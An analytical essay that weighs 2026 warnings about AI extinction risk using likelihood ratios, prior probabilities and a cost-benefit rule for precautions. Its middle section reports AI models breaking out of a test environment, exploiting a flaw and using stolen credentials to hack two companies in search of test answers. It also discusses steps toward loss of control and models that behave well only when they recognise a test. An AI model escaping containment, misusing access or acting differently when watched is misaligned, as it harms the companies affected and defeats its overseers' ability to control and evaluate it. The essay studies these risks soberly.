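In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the head of an AI watchdog group says the letter revealed a "strong consensus". The fact that 4% signed doesn't support that, but it also doesn't show that the other 96% disagreed. Many of them presumably do no research, and some may never have seen the letter. Mowshowitz points out that the share who signed was much higher among the most prominent people.

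The size of a warning's audience adds no evidence that the warning is true. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had over 150 million views within days. The newsletter Interconnects explains that frightening claims attract attention and that the public was already uneasy about AI. Both would have been true whether or not Coxon was right.

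### Calculating the ratio twice

Many of the same people are behind all three warnings, so calculating one likelihood ratio for the whole set is safer than multiplying three. Let the hazard be that AI will cause human extinction this century unless the companies change course. The wording of the warnings fits whether or not the hazard is real, so all the evidence comes from the fact that these people warned.

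Consider a sceptic and a trusting listener. Both assume that a typical speaker would warn 60% of the time if the hazard were real. They disagree about the rest, and every number here is an assumption:

| Assumption | Sceptic | Trusting listener |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an honest expert warns if there is no hazard | 50% | 30% |
| Share of speakers who warn 60% of the time regardless | 50% | 10% |
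| Effective number of independent judgments | 1.5 | 3 |

If there is no hazard, the sceptic expects a typical speaker to warn 55% of the time, the average of 50% and 60%. One speaker's warning therefore has a ratio of 60/55, or 1.09. The trusting listener expects a warning 33% of the time (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 60%), which gives a ratio of 60/33, or 1.82. Each then raises the ratio to the power of the effective number of judgments:

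sceptic: 1.09^1.5 = 1.14

trusting listener: 1.82^3 = 6.0

| Prior | Sceptic's posterior | Trusting listener's posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.57% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 24% |

The prior matters most. Raising it from 0.5% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 10, while replacing all the sceptic's assumptions with the trusting listener's multiplies them by about 5.

The most important of the three assumptions is whether honest experts can tell a real hazard from an imaginary one. If the trusting listener adopts only the sceptic's figure for this, the ratio falls from 6.0 to 1.6. Adopting only the sceptic's view of motives lowers it to 2.4, and only the sceptic's view of independence to 2.5.

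The public argument has been mostly about motives, but resolving the sceptic's doubts about motives would hardly change the sceptic's mind. If Coxon and his colleagues convinced the sceptic that only a tenth of speakers would warn regardless, the sceptic's ratio would rise only from 1.14 to 1.28, because the sceptic would still doubt that sincere experts know whether a catastrophe is coming.

The trusting listener should be suspicious of the 24% in the table. It is higher than Hinton's range of 10% to 20%, and a person who relies on the experts' word has no good reason to be more worried than they are. The formula allows this because it counts only whether experts gave a warning, and leaves out that they themselves think extinction is unlikely. Someone who starts at 5% because that was the median answer in a survey of AI researchers also risks counting experts twice, since the 5% already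 reflects part of the field's opinion.

### What direct evidence adds

A listener can consider incidents as well as signatures. On 21 July 2026, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment. Nolan reports that two models found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the models also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and that Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training.

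Other people could investigate this event, and they disagreed about what it meant. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, blames poor security. The engineers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the models a route to the internet. Her explanation is probably right but only partly reassuring, since people also worry about careless engineers.

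Extinction would require several more steps:

| Step | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI systems do serious harm that nobody asked for | OpenAI's models hacked at least two companies |
| The people responsible don't notice in time | Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests |
| AI takes over the work of building better AI | Anthropic reported in June that its models wrote most of the code added to its codebase |
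| People can no longer shut the system down | Not in July: Ball writes that OpenAI's staff could have switched the models off at any time |
| The system kills everyone despite all defences | Nothing comparable has happened |

The International AI Safety Report of 2026 concluded that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, the systems would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

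Measurements of progress are evidence about the third step. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Someone who expected this length to double every year, and then learned that it was doubling every four months, would have good reason to take the July letter's claim about acceleration more seriously, even without trusting any of its signers. But the same growth would occur if the systems were going to be perfectly obedient, so it provides little evidence about the last two steps.

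Suppose a listener had given a 40% chance to the first step, a 50% chance to the second if the first happened, and a 2.5% chance to everything else if both did. The product is a 0.5% chance of extinction. If the July incident convinces the listener that the first two steps are certain, the chance rises to 2.5%. This is probably too large a change, because the models were looking for test answers, and a system that tried to cause a catastrophe would have to go unnoticed for much longer.

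The signatures then add less evidence. Multiplying the new odds by the trusting listener's full ratio of 6 would raise the chance to 13%, but many of the signers were reacting to the same incident, so this would count it twice. The remaining evidence comes from what insiders know and the public doesn't, such as unpublished test results or how much of AI research the companies have already automated. If that justifies a ratio of 1.5, the chance rises from 2.5% to 3.7%.

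The signers of the 2023 statement deserve some credit for being worried three years before the incident. But their one-sentence statement didn't predict the incident, and it would have been just as true if the models had stayed where they were.

### When weak evidence is enough to act

How far to believe a warning and what to do about it are separate questions. A precaution is worth its cost when:

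fall in the probability of the disaster × loss if it happens > cost of the precaution

Suppose that, for $400 million, independent experts could spend a year examining the companies' unpublished evidence. Assume that if the hazard is real, their work has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction, and value the loss at $1,000 trillion, a little under ten years of the world's economic output. Before the warnings, the sceptic put the chance that the hazard is real at 0.5%. At that estimate, the inquiry lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 200,000, which makes it worth $5 billion. The warnings raised the estimate to only 0.57%, but that adds about $700 million to the inquiry's value, which is more than the inquiry costs.

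But the loss is so large that the inquiry was worth paying for even before anyone signed a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore applies, because the same reasoning would justify responding to any alarm. Suppose a stranger says that a new toaster will end the world, and a listener gives this one chance in a million. With the other assumptions unchanged, it would be worth spending $1 million on an inquiry into the toaster. If the stranger adds that future generations would be lost too, making the loss a million times larger, it would be worth spending $1 trillion.

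This is a good objection, and the formula alone doesn't answer it. Part of the answer is that the listener has no grounds for the 1 in 1,000. Without a mechanism, nobody can say what an inquiry into toasters would look for, or whether banning them would make the end of the world more or less likely. An inquiry into AI could start with the test environment that failed in July. Money and attention are also limited, so a government has to compare alarms with each other instead of asking whether each one passes on its own. Ball's worry about distraction applies here, since a parliament that spends time on extinction has less time for fraud.

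The rule also justifies minor precautions at much lower estimates of risk than drastic ones. Soares writes that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it as experts disagree about AI. When a bridge closes, drivers can usually take another route, and officials can reopen it the next day. Stopping AI development would mean giving up far more, so it would have to reduce the risk by correspondingly more to be justified. The July letter asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible, a request that even someone near the sceptic's estimate could support.

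An inquiry should also have a budget, an end date, and a list of findings that would justify closing it. For AI, one such finding might be that models no longer break out of test environments when they have the chance. But models often recognise when they are being tested, as Coxon told Axios, and might behave well only for that reason.
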